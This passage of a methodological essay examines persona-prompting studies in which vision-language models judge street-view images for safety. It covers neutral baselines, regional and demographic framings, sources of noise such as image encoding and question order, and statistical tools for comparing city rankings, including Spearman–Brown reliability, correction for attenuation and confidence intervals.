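GPT-5.1 has a similar problem with gender. When prompted as "a female person", it labelled 46.5% of images Unsafe, but none of the 18 female personas that also specified age and ethnicity exceeded 38.4%. If the single prompt stood for women in general, its rate should fall within the range of those 18. The averaging method may account for one or two percentage points of the difference, but hardly for eight. Perhaps asking the model to consider how someone of that gender would perceive the area gives gender more weight when the prompt mentions no other attribute.

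The gap between the genders also shrinks. In GPT-5.1, the female persona's rate is 22.1 points above the male persona's when the prompt specifies only gender, but the average gap is 6.6 points in the combined prompts. The gap falls from 16.6 to 5.9 points in Gemini and from 7.6 to 3.5 in Qwen. In these three models, the female rate is still higher in all 18 pairs of combined prompts that differ only in gender. LLaVA's average gap disappears.

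Which persona the neutral prompt most resembles can also depend on how many attributes the persona prompts specify. With single attributes, LLaVA's neutral rate is closest to the White/Caucasian persona's and furthest from the Native American persona's. With combined attributes, its six White/Caucasian rates, between 0.6% and 1.4%, are further from neutral than the rates for young Native American personas, at 3.2%. An analyst who used only the combined prompts would reach the opposite conclusion about LLaVA's default observer. Matching rates don't show that the same images got the same labels, but a claim about resemblance should at least hold when the prompt describes the person in more detail.

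It would help to know whether LLaVA adopted the combined personas. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) offers a way to check. It gave a language model a detailed persona, including an age, under ten wordings of the role instruction, and asked questions with unambiguous answers in the persona. If LLaVA couldn't state the age or gender it had just been given, its low rates would be weak evidence of how it represents the people described.

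### Seven regional framings

Zhao and colleagues compare a neutral prompt with personas more cleanly. They assembled 29,144 street views from Google and Baidu and drew a sample of 3,000, balanced by visual type, kind of settlement, country and image provider. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every scene in the sample under the neutral prompt and seven regional persona prompts.

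All eight prompts begin by asking the model to imagine looking at the scene. The regional prompts add only the phrase "as a person with a cultural background from" and the region. They have no role sentence and don't ask the model to consider how such a person would react, so the added text is much shorter than in the study of 56 cities. But the neutral prompt still doesn't mention a person, and the researchers didn't test "as a person" without a region.

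Each model did two tasks at temperature 0. It described the scene in 55 to 75 words and scored the scene from 0 to 100 for safety, liveliness, wealth, beauty, boredom and depression. Each task produced 72,000 outputs.

In all three models, the descriptions for Europe and Northern America were the closest to the neutral ones. Their average cosine distance of 0.134 was about 23% below that of the other six regions. The two regions furthest away were Oceania and Latin America and the Caribbean, at 0.180 each.

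The results for the scores were similar. In every model, the Europe and Northern America framing changed the scores least and the Sub-Saharan Africa framing changed them most. The framings for Central and Southern Asia (0.29 to 0.34 standard deviations) and Latin America and the Caribbean (0.30 to 0.33) were in between.

The pattern holds when the seven regions are replaced with larger or smaller ones. With five larger regions, the combined region of Europe and Northern America was again closest to neutral in both tasks. With twenty smaller ones, Northern America and Western Europe had the descriptions closest to neutral, and those two regions, along with Australia and New Zealand, had the smallest score shifts. The pattern also appeared in descriptions generated by three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Gemma 3 27B, on a smaller set of 140 images.

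Zhao and colleagues also tried a weaker prompt on 140 images, 20 per region. This prompt gives the region as context without asking the model to role-play. They plot the distances for both prompts but don't give the numbers in the text. The comparison tests whether role-play causes the distances, but it can't show why one region is closer to neutral than another, because the weaker prompt still names the region.

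### A standpoint or a weak label

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' default is "a culturally situated reference point" closer to Europe and North America than to other regions. Beneduce and colleagues similarly say that the results from their neutral prompt most resemble those for a male, middle-aged observer who is White or associated with lighter skin. If they are right, a user who names no observer still gets results that reflect some observers' views more than others'.

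The same data would arise if some labels gave the model less information than others. English-language text often leaves an observer's origin unstated when it is European or North American, and mentions it otherwise. A model trained on such text might treat "from Europe and Northern America" as adding almost nothing, and so change its answer very little. "Male" and "White" could also add little information for the same reason. The default might then match the views of Europeans no better than those of anyone else. Distance from neutral can't distinguish these explanations, since it measures only how much a label changes the answer.

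Some results fit the idea of a standpoint poorly. Australia and New Zealand have most of Oceania's population, and their framing was among the closest to neutral when the models scored scenes for twenty regions. Yet "Oceania" moved the descriptions as far as any of the seven labels. The two results come from different tasks, but they suggest that a region's name matters as well as the culture of its people. In LLaVA 34B, the male persona's unsafe rate (9.0%) is further from the neutral rate (14.9%) than the rates for the female persona and all three ages are. Beneduce and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on agreement in the four main models, and point out that a persona that barely shifts the overall rate will necessarily agree with neutral on most images.

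The tone of the neutral descriptions more strongly suggests a standpoint. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is entirely positive, they averaged 0.97 for scenes in Australia and New Zealand and 0.92 for Northern America and Western Europe, against 0.80 for Western Africa and 0.77 for the Caribbean. The regional pattern remained after adjustment for the visual type of the scene. But the Pacific islands came second, at 0.95, and Middle Africa scored about the same as Western Europe. The streets may also differ in ways the adjustment misses.

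Several experiments would help to tell the explanations apart:

- **People from several regions judge the same images.** If the default has a European and North American standpoint, its answers should match those of people from there best. A weak label makes no such prediction.
- **The labels become equally detailed.** The prompts could describe a person from Lyon and one from Nairobi with the same number of facts about their homes and daily journeys. If "Europe" was merely a weak label, the European persona should now move the answers about as far as the Kenyan one.
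- **The label has no content.** "A person with a cultural background" names no region. If it moves the descriptions by about 0.13, the distance for Europe and Northern America may reflect nothing more than the added phrase.
- **The neutral prompt changes language.** Zhao and colleagues used only English, which may itself suggest an English-speaking observer. If the default moved with the language, the standpoint would belong to the prompt as much as to the model.

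Human descriptions are available so far only for Britain and Ireland. On 1,000 images, telling the models that the observer had a UK background moved their descriptions 0.005 to 0.016 closer to the human ones, leaving a distance of about 0.52. A gain this small could mean that the models' default is already close to a British view, or that the label has little effect.

For now, the safer conclusion is that the models react unequally to different labels. A standpoint in the models could plausibly explain this, but supporting that explanation would require human judgements from more than one region.

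### A neutral context at one end of the range

A neutral prompt can also be unusual in a study without personas. Trhlik and colleagues ranked 15 countries using a bare question and the same question inside four writing tasks. They measured how much each model favoured the Global North by subtracting the average rank of the seven northern countries from that of the eight southern ones. This gap changed between contexts by an average of 1.9 places on subjective traits, compared with 0.4 on factual ones.

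All five models shifted towards the Global North under the neutral prompt and towards the Global South when writing a video blog script, relative to their own average over the five contexts. An audit that uses only the bare question therefore measures each model near the northern end of its own range. That position is relative, and on subjective traits Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the Global South overall.

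The reasoning the models wrote before each choice suggests why a question with no added context still acts as a context. Under the neutral prompt, the reasoning was formal and essay-like, closer to the school essay than to the Reddit post or the video script, and it contained more hedging than in the other four contexts. In the second experiment, on choices between outcomes, the neutral prompt was the second most divergent context after Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues describe it as "often an outlier rather than an average".

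This comparison has a confound similar to the one in the persona studies. The four writing tasks each add a line before the question and another after the options, and the neutral prompt has neither. The neutral prompt's results may differ from the others partly because it is the only prompt that doesn't ask for a piece of writing. A control could ask for "a text" without specifying the kind. The result still matters for anyone who uses a city ranking from a bare question in a planning report, because the bare question can be an extreme case.

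### Other baselines

Averaging over a dozen paraphrases of the neutral prompt reduces the effect of any one wording. But none of the paraphrases assigns a role or a writing task, so if the original prompt's results fall at one end of the range across all prompts, the paraphrases' average probably will too.

Averaging over personas always puts the baseline within their range, but its value depends heavily on which personas are on the list. The averages here give each persona's published rate equal weight.

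| Baseline | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.1 | LLaVA 1.6 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 22.7% | 24.9% | 18.7% | 5.5% |
| Two genders | 27.5% | 35.0% | 35.5% | 10.8% |
| Three ages | 28.7% | 39.2% | 31.7% | 13.7% |
| Six races or ethnicities | 31.2% | 27.5% | 23.6% | 19.8% |
| 36 combined personas | 29.3% | 29.9% | 29.7% | 1.9% |

Every person has a gender, an age and an ethnicity, so if the model consistently simulated one population, these averages should be similar, given suitable weights. With equal weights, GPT-5.1's averages range from 23.6% to 35.5%. Researchers could weight by population shares instead, but they would have to choose between the population of the city in the photograph, the country and the world.

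Using the mean over personas as the baseline also makes each persona's effect depend on the others, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. LLaVA's Native American persona pulls the average unsafe rate for race and ethnicity up to 19.8%. The Hispanic/Latino persona's unsafe rate is 6.2 points below that average, although it is 7.7 points above the neutral prompt's.

da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, used a persona average for free text. They had two small open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma4, judge 50 urban images as 24 personas and also as a neutral observer. In Qwen's written justifications, two persona outputs for the same image had an average cosine similarity of 0.564, and the neutral output had a similarity of 0.550 with the mean of the persona outputs. The researchers describe the neutral outputs as broadly aligned with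 the persona pool.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because a mean vector averages out differences between individual texts. In a large pool where two texts have an average similarity of s, a single text has an average similarity of about √s with the mean, which is 0.75 for s = 0.564. If 0.55 is the neutral output's similarity with the mean, that output is far from typical. If 0.55 is instead the average of its similarities with the individual texts, it is about as typical as a persona's output. A fair test would compare each persona output with the mean in the same way. da Silva and colleagues caution that the pool has about 1,200 outputs per image and each neutral condition only five.

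The matched role-play control is the best baseline for measuring the effect of an identity, because it differs from the persona prompt only in the description of the person. The original neutral prompt is still the right baseline for an analyst who has already published a ranking with it and wants to know what a persona would have changed. Human ratings are the only baseline that doesn't come from the model, but the 51% of images labelled Unsafe in the street-view study can't serve as a target level, because splitting the scores at the median produced that share.

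A study that publishes every city's unsafe rate under every prompt, including the control, lets readers subtract whichever baseline suits their question.

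## Separating the effect of the prompt from noise

Rerunning any baseline gives slightly different rates. Beneduce and colleagues repeated the neutral prompt alongside the race and ethnicity personas. The average unsafe rate went from 5.5% to 5.9% for LLaVA, from 24.9% to 25.5% for Gemini, from 22.7% to 21.6% for Qwen and from 18.7% to 18.8% for GPT-5.1. The male persona had raised Qwen's rate by 0.93 points, less than the 1.1-point change from repeating the neutral prompt.

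Several factors can change a city's rate even when the question in the prompt stays the same. Their effect on a comparison of two prompts depends on whether both prompts share them.

| Source of variation | Do two prompts on the same images share it? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness between repeated calls | No | More runs |
| Updates to the model or its servers | Yes, if the prompts run at the same time | Running all prompts together |
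| Order of questions or answer options | Partly, if the order is the same | Averaging over orders |
| Encoding of the image file | Partly, if the files are the same | Averaging over encodings |
| Season, weather and traffic in the photograph | Mostly | Photographs of each place from several dates |
| Which streets represent the city | Mostly | More images per city |

Variation shared by both prompts largely cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, so it has little effect on Δ. It raises ρ, however, because two rankings that contain the same errors agree more than they should. The entries marked "partly" are sources of variation that the prompts share only in part. Both prompts receive the same file, but a tiny feature of that file may push the model's answer one way under the neutral prompt and the other way under a persona.

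### How far a score moves when the street stays the same

*You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (Tan, 2026) measured most of these sources on one scale. It used CityPulse, a dataset of Google Street View photographs taken repeatedly from the same kerbside positions in five US cities between 2007 and 2023. Annotators had marked every substantial redevelopment, and the 435 positions without any gave 4,648 pairs of photographs from consecutive visits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, run at temperature zero, scored each photograph from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, including safety, wealth and greenery.

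Two places in the same city differed by 1.19 points on average. A map of one city is supposed to show differences of this kind, so it makes sense to compare other differences against this average.

| What changed | Average difference in score | Share of the difference between places |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, first batch | 0.01 | 1% |
| Nothing, second batch | 0.24 | 20% |
| Encoding of the image | 0.52 | 43% |
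| Order of the twelve questions | 0.53 | 45% |
| Nothing, but two months passed | 0.58 | 49% |
| Photograph of the same street | 0.80 | 67% |
| Place | 1.19 | 100% |

The re-encoded images differed only in their level of JPEG compression, and a person could not have told them apart. Tan calls the variation from re-encoding and reordering the noise floor, because it arises without any change in the photograph. An analyst who repeated the first batch's calls and saw differences of 0.01 would have concluded that the scores were almost perfectly stable, but saving the image at another quality setting would have changed them fifty times as much.

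Temperature zero did not guarantee repeatable answers either. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates among the causes of such variation. In Tan's second batch, identical requests differed by 0.24 points. Between the batches, scores on six of the twelve qualities also moved in a consistent direction, by up to 0.32 points. The service that relayed the requests can use several Google endpoints, and the record doesn't show which one answered the first batch.

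Using a new photograph of the same street made the largest difference to scores. One Oakland street's scores differed by 1.08 points between photographs taken in June 2021 and January 2023, although nothing had been built or removed there. In the January photograph, the trees were bare and the sky was overcast. On average, liveliness scores differed more between two photographs of the same street than between two different streets.

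Tan also computed the reliability of a single photograph, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between places. It averaged 0.58 over the twelve qualities and was 0.57 for safety, compared with 0.80 for greenery and 0.40 for pavement condition. Safety scores probably depend more than greenery scores on who happens to be on the street when the camera passes.

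Averaging over several question orders is an easy way to remove part of this noise. In the second batch of 400 photographs from the unchanged positions, a new photograph moved the score by 0.84 points with one order and by 0.67 with an average over four. More orders would bring it down to about 0.6. About half of the variance therefore comes from the scoring and the other half from what the two photographs show. Using one fixed order for every photograph wouldn't remove the noise from scoring, because the effect of an order differs from one photograph to the next.

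These figures don't apply directly to the 56 cities, because only one model scored the repeated photographs, it answered twelve questions at a time, and it gave scores instead of labels. Some of the 0.80 may also reflect small real changes, such as new signs or fresh paint, that the annotators didn't count as redevelopment. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is in both studies, had a noise floor of 0.24 points for re-encoding and 0.49 for reordering on a separate set of 150 images. So the problem isn't limited to Gemini, but its size should be measured for each model and prompt.

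### Errors that more images don't remove

Averaging works when errors are independent, but some errors are correlated. Street View cars photograph a city in campaigns, so neighbouring streets are often photographed in the same month and season, and perhaps on the same day. Tan found that the changes in score at two unchanged positions had a correlation of 0.06 if both pairs of photographs came from the same two campaigns, and zero otherwise.

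A correlation of 0.06 sounds negligible, but it limits what averaging can do. If individual changes have a standard deviation σ and any two have a correlation c, the average over n positions has

standard error = σ × √[c + (1 − c) ÷ n].

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With Tan's σ of 0.83 points, the average over 100 positions would have a standard error of 0.08 if the errors were independent, and of 0.22 if they had a correlation of 0.06. With that correlation, the standard error stays above 0.20 however many positions are averaged, while redevelopment typically moved the affected scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Comparing redeveloped streets with unchanged ones from the same campaigns cancels the shared error.

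The correlation was much higher for greenery, at 0.26, because the trees photographed in one campaign are either all in leaf or all bare. This could matter for a ranking by safety, since greenery is among the keywords the models in the street-view study gave to justify the label Safe. If most of one city's photographs came from a winter campaign, the city might look less safe under every prompt than it would in June.

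An error can also affect a whole run of a model, and this probably happened with LLaVA. For the gender and age personas, its average unsafe rate had a standard deviation between runs of 2.4 to 4.4 points, compared with at most 0.9 for the other three models. Independent randomness in the labels can't account for this, because even if every label were a coin toss, the average over these 56 cities would vary by only about 1.6 points from run to run. Beneduce and colleagues don't identify a cause.

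The bootstrap over cities can't detect such a shift, because it uses rates averaged over the runs. LLaVA's elderly persona has a Δ of +3.45 points, with a published interval of 2.36 to 4.73. The persona's two runs have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so their mean has a standard error of about 1.8 points from variation between runs alone. An interval that included this variation would be much wider and might include zero. The young persona's shift of 16 points is too large to explain this way, but two runs are too few to estimate any spread reliably.

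### The sampling error of a city's rate

Repeated runs also don't measure the error from judging only a few streets. Wang splits the variance of a benchmark score into prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A model that always gives the same answer has no prediction noise, but a different set of questions would still change its score. In a city ranking, data noise comes from the choice of images.

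If a share p of all streets in a city would get the label Unsafe, and the study uses n of them chosen at random, the city's rate has

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n].

The table applies this to cities where the true share is 25%. The last column shows the smallest statistically significant difference between the measured shares of two such cities with the same number of images.

| Images per city | Example | Standard error | Significant difference |
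|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Amsterdam, Copenhagen | 19 points | 54 points |
| 25 | Prague, Bucharest | 9 points | 24 points |
| 60 | New York | 6 points | 15 points |
| 200 | – | 3 points | 8 points |

The formula is only a rough guide for five images, since the rate can take just six values in a single run. The row for 25 images matters most because the median city in the street-view study has that many. With 25 images each, two cities in the middle of the ranking could be 20 points apart by chance.

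More runs would hardly reduce the error in a city's rate, because at a temperature of 0.1 a model gives most images the same label every time. Nearly all of the error comes from the choice of images, so using more images would reduce it a great deal. Testing consistency does not require human scores, so the test could use the full Place Pulse dataset, which has nearly 2,000 images per city on average.

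### Why two prompts can agree on a ranking that is mostly chance

If 56 cities all had the same share of unsafe-looking streets, 25%, the rates measured from 25 images of each would run from roughly 5% to 45%, and the resulting ranking would be due entirely to chance. A second prompt that changed very few labels on the same images would produce almost the same ranking, so ρ would be close to 1. A new set of photographs would put the cities in an unrelated order, and the two prompts would agree just as well on that order.

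Real cities do differ, so the question is how much of the agreement comes from lasting differences. Let T be the variance of the cities' true rates, S the variance that the choice of images adds, and E the variance from everything the two prompts don't share. If both sets of rates are equally spread out, their expected correlations are

same images: (T + S) ÷ (T + S + E)

new images for the second prompt: T ÷ (T + S + E).

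The difference between the two is S's share of the total variance. One can estimate this share for GPT-5.1 by calculating approximate unsafe rates from the precision and recall that Beneduce and colleagues publish for individual cities. Under the neutral prompt, these rates have a standard deviation of about 17 points. Sampling error, calculated from each city's rate and number of images, is typically about 8.4 points, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variance.

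By this estimate, GPT-5.1's neutral ranking would correlate at about 0.75 with a neutral ranking based on new photographs and the same wording. New photographs would therefore change the ranking about as much as the female persona does (ρ = 0.77), which is the persona that changes this model's ranking most.

The estimate is rough because it treats the images as a random sample of each city's streets and uses the correlation of the rates in place of the correlation of the ranks. The ranks may well be less reliable than the rates, since about half of the cities have similar rates of roughly 12% or less. Still, the male persona's ρ of 0.94 is evidence that the wording makes little difference on these images, though it doesn't help determine whether Prague belongs above or below Bucharest.

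### The same prompt as a ceiling

The ρ between two runs of the neutral prompt is the reference value for a persona's ρ. If those two runs give city rankings that correlate at 0.80, a persona with no effect would also correlate with neutral at about 0.80. An observed value of 0.74 would then mean that most of the disagreement with neutral is noise and little of it is due to the persona.

Random error lowers correlations in general. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality test with a reliability of 0.40, which can't be expected to correlate at more than √0.40, or about 0.63, with anything, even something measured perfectly. When both measurements contain error, with reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the ceiling is √(r₁ × r₂). Charles Spearman, after whom ρ is named, turned this round in 1904 to estimate what the correlation would be without the error:

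corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(r₁ × r₂).

This is the correction for attenuation. LLaVA's average ρ over the eleven personas is 0.74. If both prompts had a reliability of 0.80, the corrected correlation would be 0.74 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.93. The 0.80 is a made-up value, because the paper doesn't report how well the city rankings from two runs agree. The standard deviations between runs can't replace that figure, since a run that raised every city's score equally would have a different average but the same ranking. The researchers have two runs of every prompt, so they could compute the reliability without new data.

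Reliability depends on the whole setup, not just the model. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) had GPT models rate metaphors in two separate sessions. GPT-4o-mini's ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 through the API, but only at 0.66 to 0.91 through the chat window. A reliability figure from another paper is therefore a poor substitute for repeating the run in your own setup.

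The choice of ceiling also depends on the question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* distinguishes between test–retest reliability, measured by running the same prompt again, and parallel-forms reliability, measured by running a prompt with equivalent wording. If rankings from two runs of the neutral prompt correlate at 0.95 and rankings from two paraphrases of it at 0.86, an elderly-persona ranking that correlates with the neutral one at 0.84 is clearly below the first ceiling but barely below the second. The persona prompt did change the ranking, but any rewording might have caused most of the change.

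The same comparison works for individual labels. The male persona's labels match the neutral ones on 94% to 97% of images, depending on the model. If two neutral runs also matched on 95%, the word "male" would have had almost no effect on the labels.

### When the correction misleads

Dividing by an estimated reliability is risky when that estimate may be close to zero. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied the correction to the correlation between two measures of how hard an image is for a classifier to learn, using averages over two training runs. They did this within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible for a real correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the correction's average squared error is infinite even if the reliabilities are estimated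 from separate runs.

With 56 cities, a reliability of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.66 to 0.89. If both prompts have the same reliability, correcting the observed correlation of 0.74 could give anything from 0.83 to 1.12. Li and Ni propose a more careful rule of correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals instead of the estimates. Here that gives about 0.83. In a simulation with 500 items, the rule more than halved the average squared error compared with leaving the correlation uncorrected. Its advantage depends on a well-estimated reliability, which 56 cities may not provide.

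The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. Two prompts run on the same images break this assumption if the reliability includes error from sampling the images. For GPT-5.1, the male persona's ranking has a ρ of 0.94 with the neutral ranking, and the reliability of the ranking across new images is about 0.75. Dividing 0.94 by 0.75 gives 1.25, which is impossible for a correlation. Both prompts shared the sampling error, so it didn't lower the 0.94 and shouldn't be corrected for. The correction needs a reliability from repeated runs on the same images, and even that fails if something disturbs both prompts together within each run, as may have happened with LLaVA. Li and Ni avoid shared errors by taking the two measures from different training runs.

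A more mundane mistake is to use the reliability of one run for rates averaged over several. Averages are more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. If one run has reliability r, the mean of K runs has

reliability = K × r ÷ [1 + (K − 1) × r].

If single runs correlate at r = 0.80, the mean of two runs has a reliability of 0.89 and the mean of four has 0.94. The published correlations use the mean of two runs, so if LLaVA's rankings from single runs agreed at 0.80, the right divisor would be 0.89 rather than 0.80, and the corrected value would be 0.83 rather than 0.93.

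Even a careful correction estimates ρ for noise-free rankings, which nobody has. A planner uses the actual ranking, errors included, so a report should always give the uncorrected ρ beside the corrected one.

### Averaging over runs and wordings

Reducing the noise is usually better than correcting for it afterwards. The Spearman–Brown formula also applies to paraphrases, if they are interchangeable and their errors are independent. Li and Ni measured how hard benchmark questions are for language models, using combinations of instruction wording and answer order. A single combination had a reliability of at most 0.65. An average over four would have a reliability of at most 0.88 by the formula, and an average over sixteen at most 0.97. Doubling the number of images per city would raise GPT-5.1's estimated reliability from 0.75 to about 0.86.

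Some direct evidence suggests that averaging scores from different wordings works better than averaging repeated scores from one wording. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 score 2,780 health and life science articles for quality under 58 similar prompts, ten times each. The prompts formed 16 sets, each containing prompts with nearly the same wording. In 15 of the sets, averaging ten scores from mixed wordings produced a ranking closer to a human expert's than averaging ten scores from a single wording, although the gain in correlation was usually below 0.05. The one exception had many missing scores.

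The same experiment shows why a low rate of change between runs can be misleading. When a prompt allowed only whole-number scores from 1 to 4, repeating it changed at most about 5% of the scores. Repeating a version that also allowed values in between changed 29%, yet that version ranked the articles slightly better. Coarse answers hide small changes in the model's assessment, especially when the only options are Safe and Unsafe.

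Scores should be averaged over the versions of a prompt feature only if the reported result doesn't name that feature. Li and Ni state this as a rule to apply before looking at the data. In their comparison of two small language models on school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B was 3.8 points ahead of Qwen2-1.5B when the prompt contained no worked examples and 16.6 points behind when it contained two. Averaging over both versions puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. In a street-view study, paraphrases of the neutral prompt should be averaged, but the elderly and young personas should be kept separate because the reported results name them.

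### An approximate interval for ρ

A pocket calculator is enough to add the intervals that the published correlations lack. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, improved an older method for this. Correlations can't exceed 1, so the error around a high value is lopsided. The method therefore stretches the scale, builds a symmetrical interval there and converts its ends back:

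1. Compute z = ½ × ln[(1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)].
2. Compute the standard error of z, √[(1 + ρ²/2) ÷ (n − 3)], where n is the number of cities.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors.
4. Convert each end back with ρ = (e²ᶻ − 1) ÷ (e²ᶻ + 1).

For GPT-5.1's female persona, ρ is 0.77 and n is 56. This gives a z of 1.02 with a standard error of 0.156, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.71 to 1.33. Converted back to ρ, the interval is about 0.61 to 0.87. For a ρ of 0.94, it is 0.89 to 0.97, and for LLaVA's lowest value, 0.54, it is 0.31 to 0.71. R Documentation's *Confidence interval for a Spearman correlation* describes a function that does this calculation.

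In simulations by Bonett and Wright, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 94% to 96% of cases. With the older formula, this fell to about 92% when the true correlation was 0.9. Both simulated variables followed a bell curve, or could be made to follow one by stretching their scales without changing the order of the values. LLaVA's rates can't be made to follow one this way because so many of its cities are tied at zero, so its intervals are less trustworthy.

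More cities would narrow the intervals, but slowly. For a correlation of 0.80, an interval with a total width of 0.2 requires 72 cities, and halving the width to 0.1 requires 269.

### Resampling the images within each city

The formula treats the 56 cities as a sample from a larger population of cities. A league table has a fixed list, and its readers want to know whether other photographs of the same cities would have led to the same result. Resampling images within cities addresses that directly:

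1. In each city, draw as many images as it has, at random and with replacement, from that city's own images.
2. Keep each image's labels under all prompts together, so that every prompt is still judged on the same streets.
3. Recompute the unsafe rates, the rankings, ρ and each city's rank.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of each result.

The interval for ρ then shows whether the agreement between two prompts depends on a few particular images. The intervals for the ranks are at least as useful. If the interval for Prague's rank under the neutral prompt runs from 8 to 35, a different set of photographs could produce the same change as a persona that moves Prague from 20 to 26. To include the model's randomness in the intervals, the analyst can also draw one run at random for each prompt in every repetition.

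An analyst who resamples whole cities for the average Δ shouldn't also resample the images. The spread of the cities' differences already includes the error from having few images per city, so resampling the images would count that error twice.

Resampling works badly where a city has very few images or only one kind of label. GPT-5.1 labelled all five images of Amsterdam Safe under the neutral prompt, so every resample gives Amsterdam an Unsafe rate of 0% and the estimated uncertainty is zero. But a city where 45% of streets would be labelled Unsafe has a 5% chance of producing five Safe images. The same false certainty affects the 21 or more cities where LLaVA labelled no images Unsafe. An analyst can leave out cities with fewer than 15 images, or show an exact binomial interval for each city's rate.

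A useful check is to divide each city's images at random into two halves, rank the cities on each half under the neutral prompt, and correlate the two rankings. Averaging this correlation over many random splits and then applying the Spearman–Brown formula with K = 2 gives the approximate reliability of a ranking based on all the images. This method uses the ranks themselves, unlike the estimate of 0.75 for GPT-5.1.

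Neither method can reveal an error that all of a city's photographs share. If every picture of Toronto dated from the same grey November, both halves would look equally bleak. Only photographs from other dates would reveal the error, so researchers should publish the capture dates with the labels.

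## Mistakes in comparing correlations and differences across prompts and models

An analyst can calculate every ρ and Δ correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from comparing them. Several such errors are easy to make with Beneduce and colleagues' tables, though the tables often contain enough information to correct them.

### A shift in level is not a change in order

Four personas raised Gemini's average unsafe rate by nearly the same amount, but they changed the ranking of cities to different degrees.

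| Persona | Δ | ρ with neutral | Typical shift in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +18.5 | 0.92 | 6.5 places |
| Young | +18.3 | 0.87 | 8.2 places |
| Elderly | +18.1 | 0.84 | 9.1 places |
| Native American | +17.1 | 0.94 | 5.6 places |

The elderly and Native American prompts look equivalent in the Δ column, but the elderly prompt disrupts the ranking much more. Prompts can also have the same ρ and very different Δs. In Qwen, the White/Caucasian and elderly personas both have a ρ of 0.96, but one left the average rate almost unchanged (+0.03 points) and the other raised it by 11 points.

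LLaVA's results show why people confuse the two measures. Across its eleven personas, Δ and ρ have a rank correlation of about −0.95, so the personas that raise the unsafe rate most are almost exactly the ones that change the ranking most. LLaVA gives so few Unsafe labels under the neutral prompt that some cities are tied, and a persona that adds many Unsafe labels separates them. The two measures don't match this closely for Gemini.

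The paired effect size doesn't distinguish Gemini's two personas either, at 1.74 for the elderly persona and 1.70 for the Native American one. In both cases, the differences vary between cities by about 10 points. Variation of that size reorders more cities when their rates are close together. A report therefore needs both Δ and ρ for each persona.

### ρ depends on how far apart the cities are

LLaVA's average ρ with the neutral ranking is 0.74 and Gemini's is 0.93, which seems to show that LLaVA is more sensitive to the prompt. But ρ also depends on how much the cities differ in the first place. Suppose a persona changes each city's rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 6 points, unrelated to the neutral rate. If the neutral rates have a standard deviation of s points, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of rates is

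correlation = s ÷ √(s² + 6²).

This gives 0.93 when s is 15 points, 0.78 when s is 7.5 and 0.45 when s is 3. The disturbance is the same size each time, but it reorders more cities when their rates lie within a narrow range. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

The first two values of s are close to the real ones for Gemini and LLaVA. Beneduce and colleagues fitted a line relating each model's city rates to the rates in the human labels. Dividing the slope of that line by the correlation gives the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one. The ratio is 0.23 ÷ 0.60 = 0.38 for LLaVA and 0.52 ÷ 0.66 = 0.79 for Gemini. The human rates have a standard deviation of about 19.5 points when larger samples count for more, so the models' standard deviations are roughly 7.5 and 15 points. The difference between the models' standard deviations could alone produce most of the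 gap between 0.74 and 0.93.

The standard deviation of the city differences (Δ ÷ d_z) measures how unevenly a persona moved the cities.

| Persona | Uneven movement, LLaVA | Uneven movement, Gemini | ρ, LLaVA | ρ, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 4.7 points | 5.5 points | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Elderly | 4.7 points | 10.4 points | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Native American | 18.6 points | 10.1 points | 0.54 | 0.94 |

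The male persona moved LLaVA's cities slightly more evenly than Gemini's, yet LLaVA has the lower ρ. The elderly persona moved Gemini's cities more than twice as unevenly as LLaVA's, yet ρ is almost the same in both models. LLaVA is the more sensitive model by both measures only for the Native American persona. The comparison in points also isn't entirely fair, because a city with no Unsafe labels can't fall any further, which keeps LLaVA's differences small. LLaVA's many ties and its variation between runs also lower its ρ.

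The same problem affects rankings of AI models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports relatively low correlations between benchmarks and one category of chat tasks. All the models scored between 90% and 95% in that category, so small variations were enough to reorder them.

The choice of groups can even reverse the sign of a correlation. In *BenchScope* (2026), the scores of 4,576 models on a mathematics test and a reasoning test have a ρ of about +0.5, but in a selected subset of 188 models, ρ is −0.64. The paper attributes the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes. For the same reason, a ρ calculated over European cities isn't comparable with one over cities worldwide. If the cities in the first example had a standard deviation of 15 points worldwide but only 5 within Europe, the same disturbance of 6 points would give a correlation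 of 0.93 worldwide and 0.64 within Europe.

To compare models fairly, an analyst should use the same cities for every model. For each model, the analyst should report each persona's ρ, the spread of the neutral rates, and the ρ between two neutral runs.

### Percentage points from different starting levels
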